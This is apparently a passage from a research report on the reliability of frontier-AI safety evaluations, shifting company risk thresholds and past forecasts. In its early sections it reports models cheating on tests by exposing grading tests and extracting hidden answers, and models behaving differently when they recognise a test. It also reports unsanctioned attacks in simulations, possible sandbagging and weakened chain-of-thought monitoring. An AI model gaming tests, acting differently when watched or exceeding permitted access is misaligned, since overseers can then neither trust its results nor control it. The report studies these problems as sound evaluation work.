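A model can also find the answers while the test is running. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. Other answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where an ordinary search could turn them up.

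A test can leak information about its answers even when its data is private. One of OpenAI's older biology tests used unpublished results on which proteins bind to a target. Each problem listed five similar candidates, exactly one of which worked, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many to look for. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a variable name in the test's software that included "single_true".

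The hint that one of five answers was right would let a model score 20 per cent by blind guessing, and OpenAI's mark was only 30 per cent. The final Astra scored 0.0 per cent, so it probably did not use the hint, but OpenAI still retired the test.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol time horizon

Cheating is harder to correct for, because it can make an estimate too high or too low depending on how testers score it. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set of tools. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

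| How METR counts cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure probably makes the estimate too low, since Sol might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Excluding those runs avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

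The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to roughly 18 months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is probably right, but the time horizon provided almost no evidence for it. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so a different version of the same test might have produced figures that were closer together.

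METR found such open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider whether the model had only learned to avoid detection.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that question harder to answer. Testers usually measure it by searching a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for remarks about being tested. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

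Anthropic also looks for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness are connected to something the model chose to do.

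| Model | Test | Where testers looked | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception tests, very high effort | Chain of thought | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception tests, very high effort | Chain of thought | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception tests, maximum effort | Chain of thought | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replays of coding work at OpenAI | Chain of thought | 2.8% |
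| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of coding work at OpenAI | Chain of thought | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal activity | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal activity | 43% |

Percentages from different tests aren't comparable, but in each test the newer model showed more evaluation awareness. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than Astra. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had also become more aware, going from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

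A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use at OpenAI. The tasks were long, and in each one an agent ran into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. If a model misidentifies a safety test as a test of persistence, for example, it might push past a warning that it would obey in real use.

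The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large effect in the other direction. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on one task, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice spent a few days on this single task and calls the result very tentative. The result is also consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

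Evaluation awareness weakens evidence about a model's abilities less than evidence about its tendencies. A model that knows it is being tested could hide a skill, which makes failure less informative, but if it breaks into a hardened operating system without cheating, it has the skill to do so. Tests of tendencies become less reliable whatever the result, since a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing around it is real.

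Astra made fewer unauthorized attacks than Sol in one set of tests and more in another. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. Sol attacked that target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking tests that appeared to have internet access by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than Sol did. Astra made them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

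Astra therefore looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and more dangerous in AISI's. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI does not yet know how much this affected its attacks. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognized a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do to a real target. Apollo had a similar problem with its more favorable results, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

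### How well the remedies work

Fresh tests are the best remedy for contamination. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still produced working attacks at a much higher rate than Sol, so memory can't be the main reason for its lead. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how 19 privately developed programs function without seeing their source code. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7 per cent for Sol. Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), applied the same idea to a whole network. But fresh tests don't stay fresh. The flaws used in the rebuilt ExploitBench are now public, and future models may train on them.

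Removing refusals made little difference to Astra's results in biological design. The helpful-only version did slightly better than ordinary Astra at predicting coronavirus cell entry (0.45 compared with 0.42) and the evolution of a bacterial virus (12.58 compared with 13.13, where lower is better). It did slightly worse on the human protein test. Refusals therefore don't explain why Astra fell short of OpenAI's Critical marks. These results don't rule out deliberate underperformance, because a helpful-only model could still do that.

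Outside replication can show whether a surprising result depends on one group's methods. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The jump is a safety concern because monitors learn less from a model that doesn't need to write down its reasoning. AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test on a different and broader set of tasks, which put the figure at roughly 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. This agreement makes contamination a less likely explanation for AISI's result, although Astra was close to saturating the second set of tasks.

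Replication is less useful when the developer controls what outsiders can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of this review, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Studying a model's internal activity could reveal awareness of being tested, or sandbagging, that never appears in what the model writes, but so far there is less evidence that this works. Anthropic's figure of 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 suggests that awareness often affected what the model did. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't use the figure to correct the other results.

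As a more practical check, OpenAI replayed real work by having Sol and Astra continue 54,218 old coding tasks from inside the company, with another model simulating the responses of their tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53 per cent. Among tasks where neither model mentioned being in a test, the fall was about 57 per cent, so test awareness that the models put in writing doesn't account for the improvement. But Astra recognized these replays as tests more than three times as often as Sol did, and the method will become less useful if that trend continues.

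### Which way the errors point

Cybersecurity tests probably underestimate what models can do. Contamination inflates scores on published flaws, but Astra also succeeded against new flaws, private programs and real targets, where memorization could not have helped much. More time and computing power would probably have produced more successes. Simulated networks lack defenders, which leads tests to overestimate models, but mainly in how often their attacks would work against a well-guarded company.

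In biology, whether tests overstate or understate a model's capability depends on the threshold. Exam scores probably overstate how much a model can help a novice in a laboratory, as the Active Site trial suggests. For new weapons, weak elicitation and possible sandbagging would both make models look less capable than they are, by an unknown amount.

Sol's time horizon for AI research could be too low or too high by a large factor. But METR's tasks are tidier than real research, which tends to make models look more useful for that research than they are.

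The errors are most troubling in tests of whether a model would act outside human control. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that tests make models look worse than they are, while peralice's results suggest that a newer model behaves better when it knows what a test is measuring. Nobody can yet tell which effect is larger for a given model, so a developer that measures a low rate of misbehavior doesn't know whether to adjust it up or down.

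## Comparing ratings from different years

A rating from 2023 would be hard to compare with one from 2026 even if every test were reliable, because the companies have rewritten what the ratings mean. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack in September 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also had a Critical level, which a model could reach by producing working zero-day exploits "across all software projects" without human help. Astra failed 140 of Irregular's 226 challenges, so it fell well short of that standard. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the phrase to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is much easier to meet. OpenAI kept the wording of the other route to Critical, which is carrying out novel attacks from a general goal.

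### What OpenAI changed

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI scored each danger twice, before and after safeguards, on a four-level scale from Low to Critical. Since 2025, it has given one rating, for capability alone, and judged separately whether the safeguards are good enough. The same product could therefore have been rated Medium after safeguards under the old rules and High under the new ones.

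OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because those levels had played no operational part in its work. In 2023, a model that helped experts make a known weapon counted as Medium, but since 2025 such a model has had no label. As a result, the ratings no longer show progress until a model reaches High.

The definitions for weapons also changed, in one way that tends to lower ratings and another that tends to raise them. A model used to be rated High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat, because OpenAI saw even a weak threat as an early sign of worse ones. Now only a "highly dangerous" novel threat counts, and a model that enables an expert to develop one is rated Critical. The old framework compared models with existing resources such as textbooks and search engines, which keep improving. The new one compares them with the tools of 2021, so a model's help can count toward its rating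 even if a search engine might give the same help in 2026.

OpenAI's High threshold for AI research probably became harder to reach. In the 2023 framework, the model autonomy category covered both self-replication and research. A model was High if it could do open-ended machine learning work on a company's real code and that work was a significant step toward self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a code change that trains a new model to edit code better. Agents were already writing much of OpenAI's research code when the company released Astra, so Astra may well have met that description. OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement because the current threshold requires an effect as large as giving every researcher a capable engineer.

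Persuasion no longer has a rating. In 2023, its Critical level described content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Astra's lack of a persuasion rating is not evidence that it is bad at persuasion.

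In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to cover new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any model reached Critical. Instead, it rated Astra under almost exactly the 2025 definition, about two weeks after saying it was rewriting the framework.

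### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model's AI Safety Level described both what the model could do and the protections applied to it. Since October 2024, the levels have described only the protections, so "ASL-3" in 2025, unlike "ASL-2" in 2023, did not describe what a model could do.

The burden of proof changed at the same time. The first policy relied on tests specified in advance. From version 2.0, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 under this rule in May 2025. The step up from ASL-2 therefore reflects both a stricter standard of proof and a better model, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

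Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, made the largest changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, compares it with version 2.2 and finds that Anthropic no longer implies it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The earlier promise had an exception, which the first policy limited to an extreme emergency and Anthropic later widened to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

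Less is known about how Google DeepMind's definitions changed. The company sharpened them in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest handling (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro below its cyber threshold before this update and Gemini 3 Pro below it afterward, but the threshold may have changed slightly in between.

| Date | Framework | Change that affects comparisons |
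|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Safety levels for both models and protections; promise to pause |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Four levels, scored before and after safeguards; persuasion included |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | First published thresholds |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Levels for protections only; positive case required; AI research threshold added; self-replication no longer triggers stricter protections automatically |
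| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Threshold added for help to state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Two levels, for ability alone; persuasion removed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Same thresholds, but ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind update | Sharper definitions |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Company plans separated from industry-wide recommendations; risk reports added; pause language removed; one AI research threshold instead of two |
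| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | AI research threshold reworded |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Lower tier of thresholds added |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Oversight trust can request outside review |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | AI research threshold reworded again |

### Six cyber scores from three tests

The tests changed as well as the definitions. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on these challenges and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later. OpenAI had used its capture-the-flag test and another test, CVE-Bench, to decide whether to rate a model High. By September 2026, it had retired both because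 models had saturated them.

OpenAI's replacements included ExploitBench, the test based on published browser flaws, and a refreshed version with 20 newer flaws. OpenAI added the refreshed version because of the risk of contamination, and published scores for both.

| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 27% |
| Capture-the-flag | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 76% |
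| ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100% |
| ExploitBench, refreshed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% |
| ExploitBench, refreshed | GPT-6 Astra | 39.0% |

On its own, the newest model's headline score gives a mostly false picture of how capabilities have changed. It jumped from 27 to 76 per cent, barely moved for eight months, reached 100 and then fell to 39.

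The scores of 27 and 76 per cent are comparable if OpenAI tested both models in the same way. Allowing more attempts could by itself raise a score substantially. A model with a 27 per cent chance of solving each challenge would solve about 79 per cent of them if it had five independent attempts at each. In practice, extra attempts help less than this, because a model that fails a challenge once is likely to fail it again. OpenAI presents the two scores as one trend, so most of the improvement is probably real.

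The increase from 76 to 78.5 per cent is not meaningful, because solving a prepared exercise and attacking a modern browser component are different tasks. The percentages don't show how much harder the second task is.

OpenAI scored both models on the same 41 flaws by the same method, so Sol's 78.5 per cent can be compared with Astra's 100. The score in Sol's launch report is not directly comparable with Astra's, because OpenAI later changed the scoring and computer setup in ways that slightly raised results. Even the 78.5 and 100 per cent scores give only a rough idea of Astra's lead. Astra may have remembered some of the flaws, which would exaggerate the lead, but it also reached the maximum score, which would hide part of it.

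The fall from 100 to 39 per cent does not measure how much Astra had relied on memory. The original test counts the best results from five attempts and gives partial credit for 16 intermediate steps, with full marks for running code on the target. OpenAI describes the refreshed test's results as how often the model ran code, which is a stricter measure. The refreshed test also uses different flaws, which may be harder to exploit.

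The most informative comparison is on the recent flaws, where Sol scored 5.5 per cent and Astra 39.0 per cent. Both models faced the same flaws, and neither scored near the maximum. Astra's score was about seven times Sol's, compared with only 1.3 times on the original test. The test of recent flaws has only 20 of them, all in one type of software, so the sevenfold lead may not hold elsewhere.

OpenAI also changed how it graded another test, SEC-Bench Pro, after finding that the public grader could not always identify which flaw an attack had used. It then published new scores of 79.1 per cent for Sol and 85.4 per cent for Astra. Without the new score for Sol, nobody could have known how much of Astra's higher score came from the change in grading.

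### Running old models on new tests

The simplest way to connect ratings from different years is to give an old model the new test, as OpenAI did with Sol. This works well for one or two generations, but the new test is too hard for models much older than that. Sol scored only 5.5 per cent on the refreshed ExploitBench, so GPT-5 and a much weaker model from 2023 would probably both score close to zero. Scores that low can't show which model was better or how far either was from succeeding.

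Old models are also hard to preserve in their original form. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. Companies withdraw old models from sale, and outsiders usually can't get the versions that don't refuse requests, which matter most for these tests. When an old model is still available, testers can use the tools of its time to measure what testers could have found then, or current tools to measure what someone could do with it today. The second measurement matters more for open-weight models, since their developers can't withdraw them.

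### Linking tests statistically

If no model from 2023 can do the tests of 2026, models from the years between can connect them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks in this way. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* controls how steeply scores rise as capability increases. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50 per cent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the available scores together.

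Suppose *a* is 1 for both an old test and a new one, and the old test's difficulty is 0. A model from 2023 scores 50 per cent on the old test, so its capability is 0. A model from 2025 scores 88 per cent on the old test, so its capability is 2. The 2025 model scores 12 per cent on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 4. A model from 2026 scores 50 per cent on the new test, so its capability is also 4. This puts the 2023 and 2026 models on one scale, even though they took different tests.

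In this example, the 2026 model's rating depends on the middle model's score on the old test. If the middle model's true score were 95 per cent instead of 88, its capability would be about 3, and the 2026 model's would rise to about 5. Small errors in scores near the top of a test can therefore cause large errors in the ratings of later models. The real index is more reliable because it has many overlapping models and tests, but saturation still makes the links between them less certain. On this curve, only infinite capability gives a score of exactly 100 per cent, so Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench sets a minimum for its capability but no maximum.

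Comparing models by a single capability number also assumes that different skills improve together. A model could rise on a general index by getting better at mathematics while its help with laboratory work stayed the same. Epoch AI's separate index of how well models exploit software flaws avoids much of this problem for cyberattack. But neither index includes the thresholds, so someone still has to decide which value of *C* corresponds to High, and decide again whenever OpenAI changes the definition.

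### Human time and fixed baselines

Task length can be compared across years without relying on any one benchmark, because ten hours of skilled work means roughly the same thing in 2023 and 2026. It can also be used to check older policies. In May 2025, Anthropic considered both of its AI research thresholds ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Nine months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a lower bound of 6 hours. A model that succeeds half the time may not meet Anthropic's standard for being able to do such tasks, but this way of ruling out the thresholds had clearly become much weaker.

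Task length is not a fully stable unit, because the results depend on who sets the human times and how testers count cheating, and because testers replace tasks that become too easy for models. There is also no obvious way to convert hours of programming into a measure of how much a model could help someone with a biological virus, so task length is most useful for assessing AI research and cyberattack capabilities.

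A fixed baseline makes ratings from different years comparable in principle if the threshold stays the same, because each rating measures the distance from the same starting point. One example is Anthropic's baseline of a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023".

Researchers cannot recreate a 2023 control group. They can block AI tools, as Active Site did, but participants may have learned biology with AI, and the websites they consult may contain AI-written text. OpenAI's 2024 baseline for research has a similar problem, because many of the people, projects and methods have changed since. Over time, the comparison depends more on guesses about how things would have gone and less on measurement.

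Companies can also change the baseline. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February, set the AI research threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 pace into one. The current version also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest extended pace without much AI help. If that fastest pace was 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average, the required pace would have risen from twice the average to three times the average. But the current version is not stricter in every respect, because it also lets a model cross the threshold by replacing the whole research staff.

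### The charge that companies moved the thresholds

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accused the company of moving the goalposts with these revisions and described the result as a plan rather than a set of commitments. Mowshowitz argued that, to an outsider, the point of the old safety levels was to bind Anthropic, so that it would either act when action became expensive or openly admit that it had not. Under version 3.0, protections depend on whether there is a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic itself judges the strength of that argument.

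The critics' best example is the threshold for AI research. Version 2.2 had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a full case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only the much higher one. Mowshowitz wanted another threshold between Claude Opus 4.6 and the point where AI progress doubles in speed. Without one, a model can pass through a range that Anthropic considered important in 2025 while its rating stays the same.

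Mowshowitz also objected that cyber operations had disappeared from the policy, perhaps because Anthropic's models would pass every test. This example is weaker because, as Williams and Freund point out, cyber operations had never been a formal category. Anthropic had only listed them for continuing assessment.

Anthropic says it found capability levels set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", a problem it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial it supported did not settle the question.

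Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more favorable. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow. They also describe an argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing could mean very expensive protections or a pause. Version 3.0 weakened that incentive by making the consequences less severe. If this is right, Anthropic had a stronger incentive to rate a model "not crossed" in 2025 than in 2026, which matters when comparing ratings from the two years.

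### One threshold in three wordings

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons provides a test of both sides, because the company published a detailed judgment of Claude Mythos 5 soon after rewording the threshold. Anthropic found that the model could probably speed up an expert team but not replace a leading specialist throughout a project. The table applies that finding to each wording.

| In force from | Ability required | Scale of harm | Mythos 5 |
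|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state program, for example by substantially speeding up existing processes | Not specified | Probably crosses |
| February 2026 | Significantly helps actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Far beyond COVID-19 | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Stands in for scarce world-leading specialists from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Does not cross, in Anthropic's judgment |

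The entries for the first two wordings are inferred from Anthropic's findings and are not the company's own ratings. But under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to treat Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said its actual verdict was much less clear than its verdicts on earlier models, so it would have had trouble showing this even if "substantially" were open to dispute.

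In 2025, Anthropic expected this threshold to require its next level of protections, ASL-4, including security that could stop states from stealing the model. In 2026, it extended its filters but kept ASL-3 security.

These facts support part of the charge. The new wording took effect on May 26, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and the model probably avoided a rating it would have received under the 2025 wording. But the timing alone is weak evidence of motive. A company could rewrite a threshold just before a model reaches it either to avoid a burdensome rating or because it discovered the ambiguity only when it had a borderline model to judge.

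The details of the rewording partly support Anthropic. "Substantially" and "significantly" are vague enough that two honest experts could disagree about the same model. Anthropic says it revised the threshold to follow the threat more closely, and the need for rare specialists is a plausible reason why so few groups could develop such weapons. The company also lowered the required scale of harm, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But the ambiguity explains why Anthropic needed clearer wording, not why it chose this one. It could also have clarified the old wording by stating how much time a model would have to save an expert team, and Mythos 5 might then have crossed the threshold.

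The suspicion that AI companies change thresholds to keep their models from reaching them fits only some of the changes. Anthropic removed a lower threshold for AI research and made its novel-weapons threshold harder to meet in the way that mattered for its next model. OpenAI, however, made its Critical threshold for cyberattack easier to meet, and 16 months later rated its own flagship model Critical in that category. A company that changes a threshold could address much of the suspicion by rating its next model under both the old and new wording. This would take little extra work, since both ratings would use the same evidence.

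## Forecasts made since 2023 and how they turned out

Dated forecasts are a more stable record of what people expected than company thresholds, which a company can reword after seeing what its models can do. Forecasts are most useful when the forecaster specified what would count as being right, but some of the best-known ones about dangerous AI were vague about this.

### Amodei's Senate testimony

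Anthropic's chief executive made an influential early forecast about biological weapons in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that the models of the time could supply some of the specialist knowledge attackers can't find in textbooks or on Google, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years, models without proper safeguards could "fill in all the missing pieces", which would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

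Amodei's forecast of two to three years meant July 2025 to July 2026. It would come true in full only if a model without safeguards could supply all the knowledge an attacker lacked. In May 2025, Anthropic first said it could not rule out that one of its models would give dangerous help with known weapons, and OpenAI followed in July. Amodei was about right on when developers would start to worry, although part of the evidence is a decision by his own company, Anthropic.

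No developer has shown that a model has the full ability that was forecast. In 2026, none of the biologists working with Claude Mythos Preview could write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Anthropic released Mythos 5 a month before the forecast's three years ended. Every attack plan that teams wrote with it had at least one critical gap.

This doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because he forecast a substantial risk. If "substantial" meant one chance in three, the ability would fail to appear two times out of three. The absence of an attack is also weak evidence against his forecast, because he warned about models without safeguards and the leading companies added them.

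Amodei said much less about cyberattacks, only that similar misuse might be possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear fields. But the first Critical rating OpenAI gave a model was for cyberattack capability.

### The Bletchley papers

In October 2023, a week before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published several papers on AI risk. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* attaches percentages to words such as "unlikely", which makes some of its forecasts easier to check.

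| Forecast for the period to 2025 | Stated likelihood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | No reported case by December 2025 |
| AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | More likely than not | Broadly right for cyberattack |
| Criminals use AI to create novel malware | "Less likely" than other criminal uses | Some experimental cases |
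| Physical supply chains still hinder sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | No public evidence against it |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no reports of a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world. In the closest case, an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of an intrusion and stepped in only for critical decisions. Five months later, Mythos Preview completed a whole attack on a simulated company network without help. The officials were right about 2025, but a forecast for 2026 would have needed a much higher probability.

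The forecast that AI would mostly amplify existing threats has lasted longer. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

In 2023, the officials considered AI immature at finding software flaws and evading detection. Models have since become very good at finding flaws. In a 2025 competition, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that organizers planted in real software. Evasion has improved less, and Astra did barely better than its predecessor in Irregular's evasion exercises.

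Other Bletchley forecasts had no deadline, so they can't be judged early or late. The UK government's *Frontier AI* raised the possibility of models that carry out their own cyberattacks on the internet, and stated that no system at the time could replicate and sustain itself there. Models did break into real companies during tests in 2026.

For the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, officials asked experts when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, might appear. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. The officials noted that many who gave early dates had a commercial interest in the technology. The year 2025 has passed without agreement that such a system exists, but the experts also disagreed about what would count as one.

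### When models would match virologists

The largest measurable error was in predicting AI performance on a virology test. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so their forecasts were off by more than five years.

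The researchers also asked specialists how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top virology team by early 2026, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That second figure fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

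The specialists estimated a slightly lower risk of an epidemic if half of non-experts could make a live virus than if a model did well on an exam, even though the first scenario seems far more dangerous. Their estimates may reflect how alarming each scenario sounded more than its effect on the chance of an epidemic.

On these figures, o3's result should have raised the estimated risk about fivefold, but a later survey found no such increase. After o3 had reached the milestone, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate was again 0.3 per cent, even though the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some participants may not have known about o3, or may have given exam scores less weight than the earlier group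 did.

The second group also predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices, but this time its forecasts were too high. About 5 per cent of the novices with AI completed the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 per cent, and the superforecasters were closest, with 16 per cent. The groups were too small for that ranking to be certain.

The forecasters had expected AI to roughly double the success rate. The trial didn't rule that out, but far fewer novices could do the work than the forecasters had thought. In a follow-up survey, 26 respondents lowered their estimate of the 2028 outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

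### How much warning the companies gave

Developers see test results before anyone else, so their public warnings should be the most accurate forecasts. OpenAI has issued three warnings shortly before a rating.

| Level | Public warning | Rating | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 18, 2025: expects upcoming models to reach it | July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | About a month |
| High, cyberattack | December 2025: upcoming models could reach it | February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | About two months |
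| Critical, cyberattack | August 7, 2026: cannot rule it out for Astra | September 1, 2026 (Astra) | 25 days |

All three forecasts were right, but OpenAI also decided the ratings, so it was judging its own forecasts. The models were probably already well into development when OpenAI issued the warnings, so the warnings were closer to early announcements than to long-range predictions.

OpenAI prepared for the biology rating before it warned the public. It said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it had already put early versions of its new safeguards on models such as o3, which was still below High. It had less time with Astra, which it had tested for only a few days before the warning. OpenAI also had not finished the planned revision of its framework, so it seems to have misjudged how fast it was progressing.

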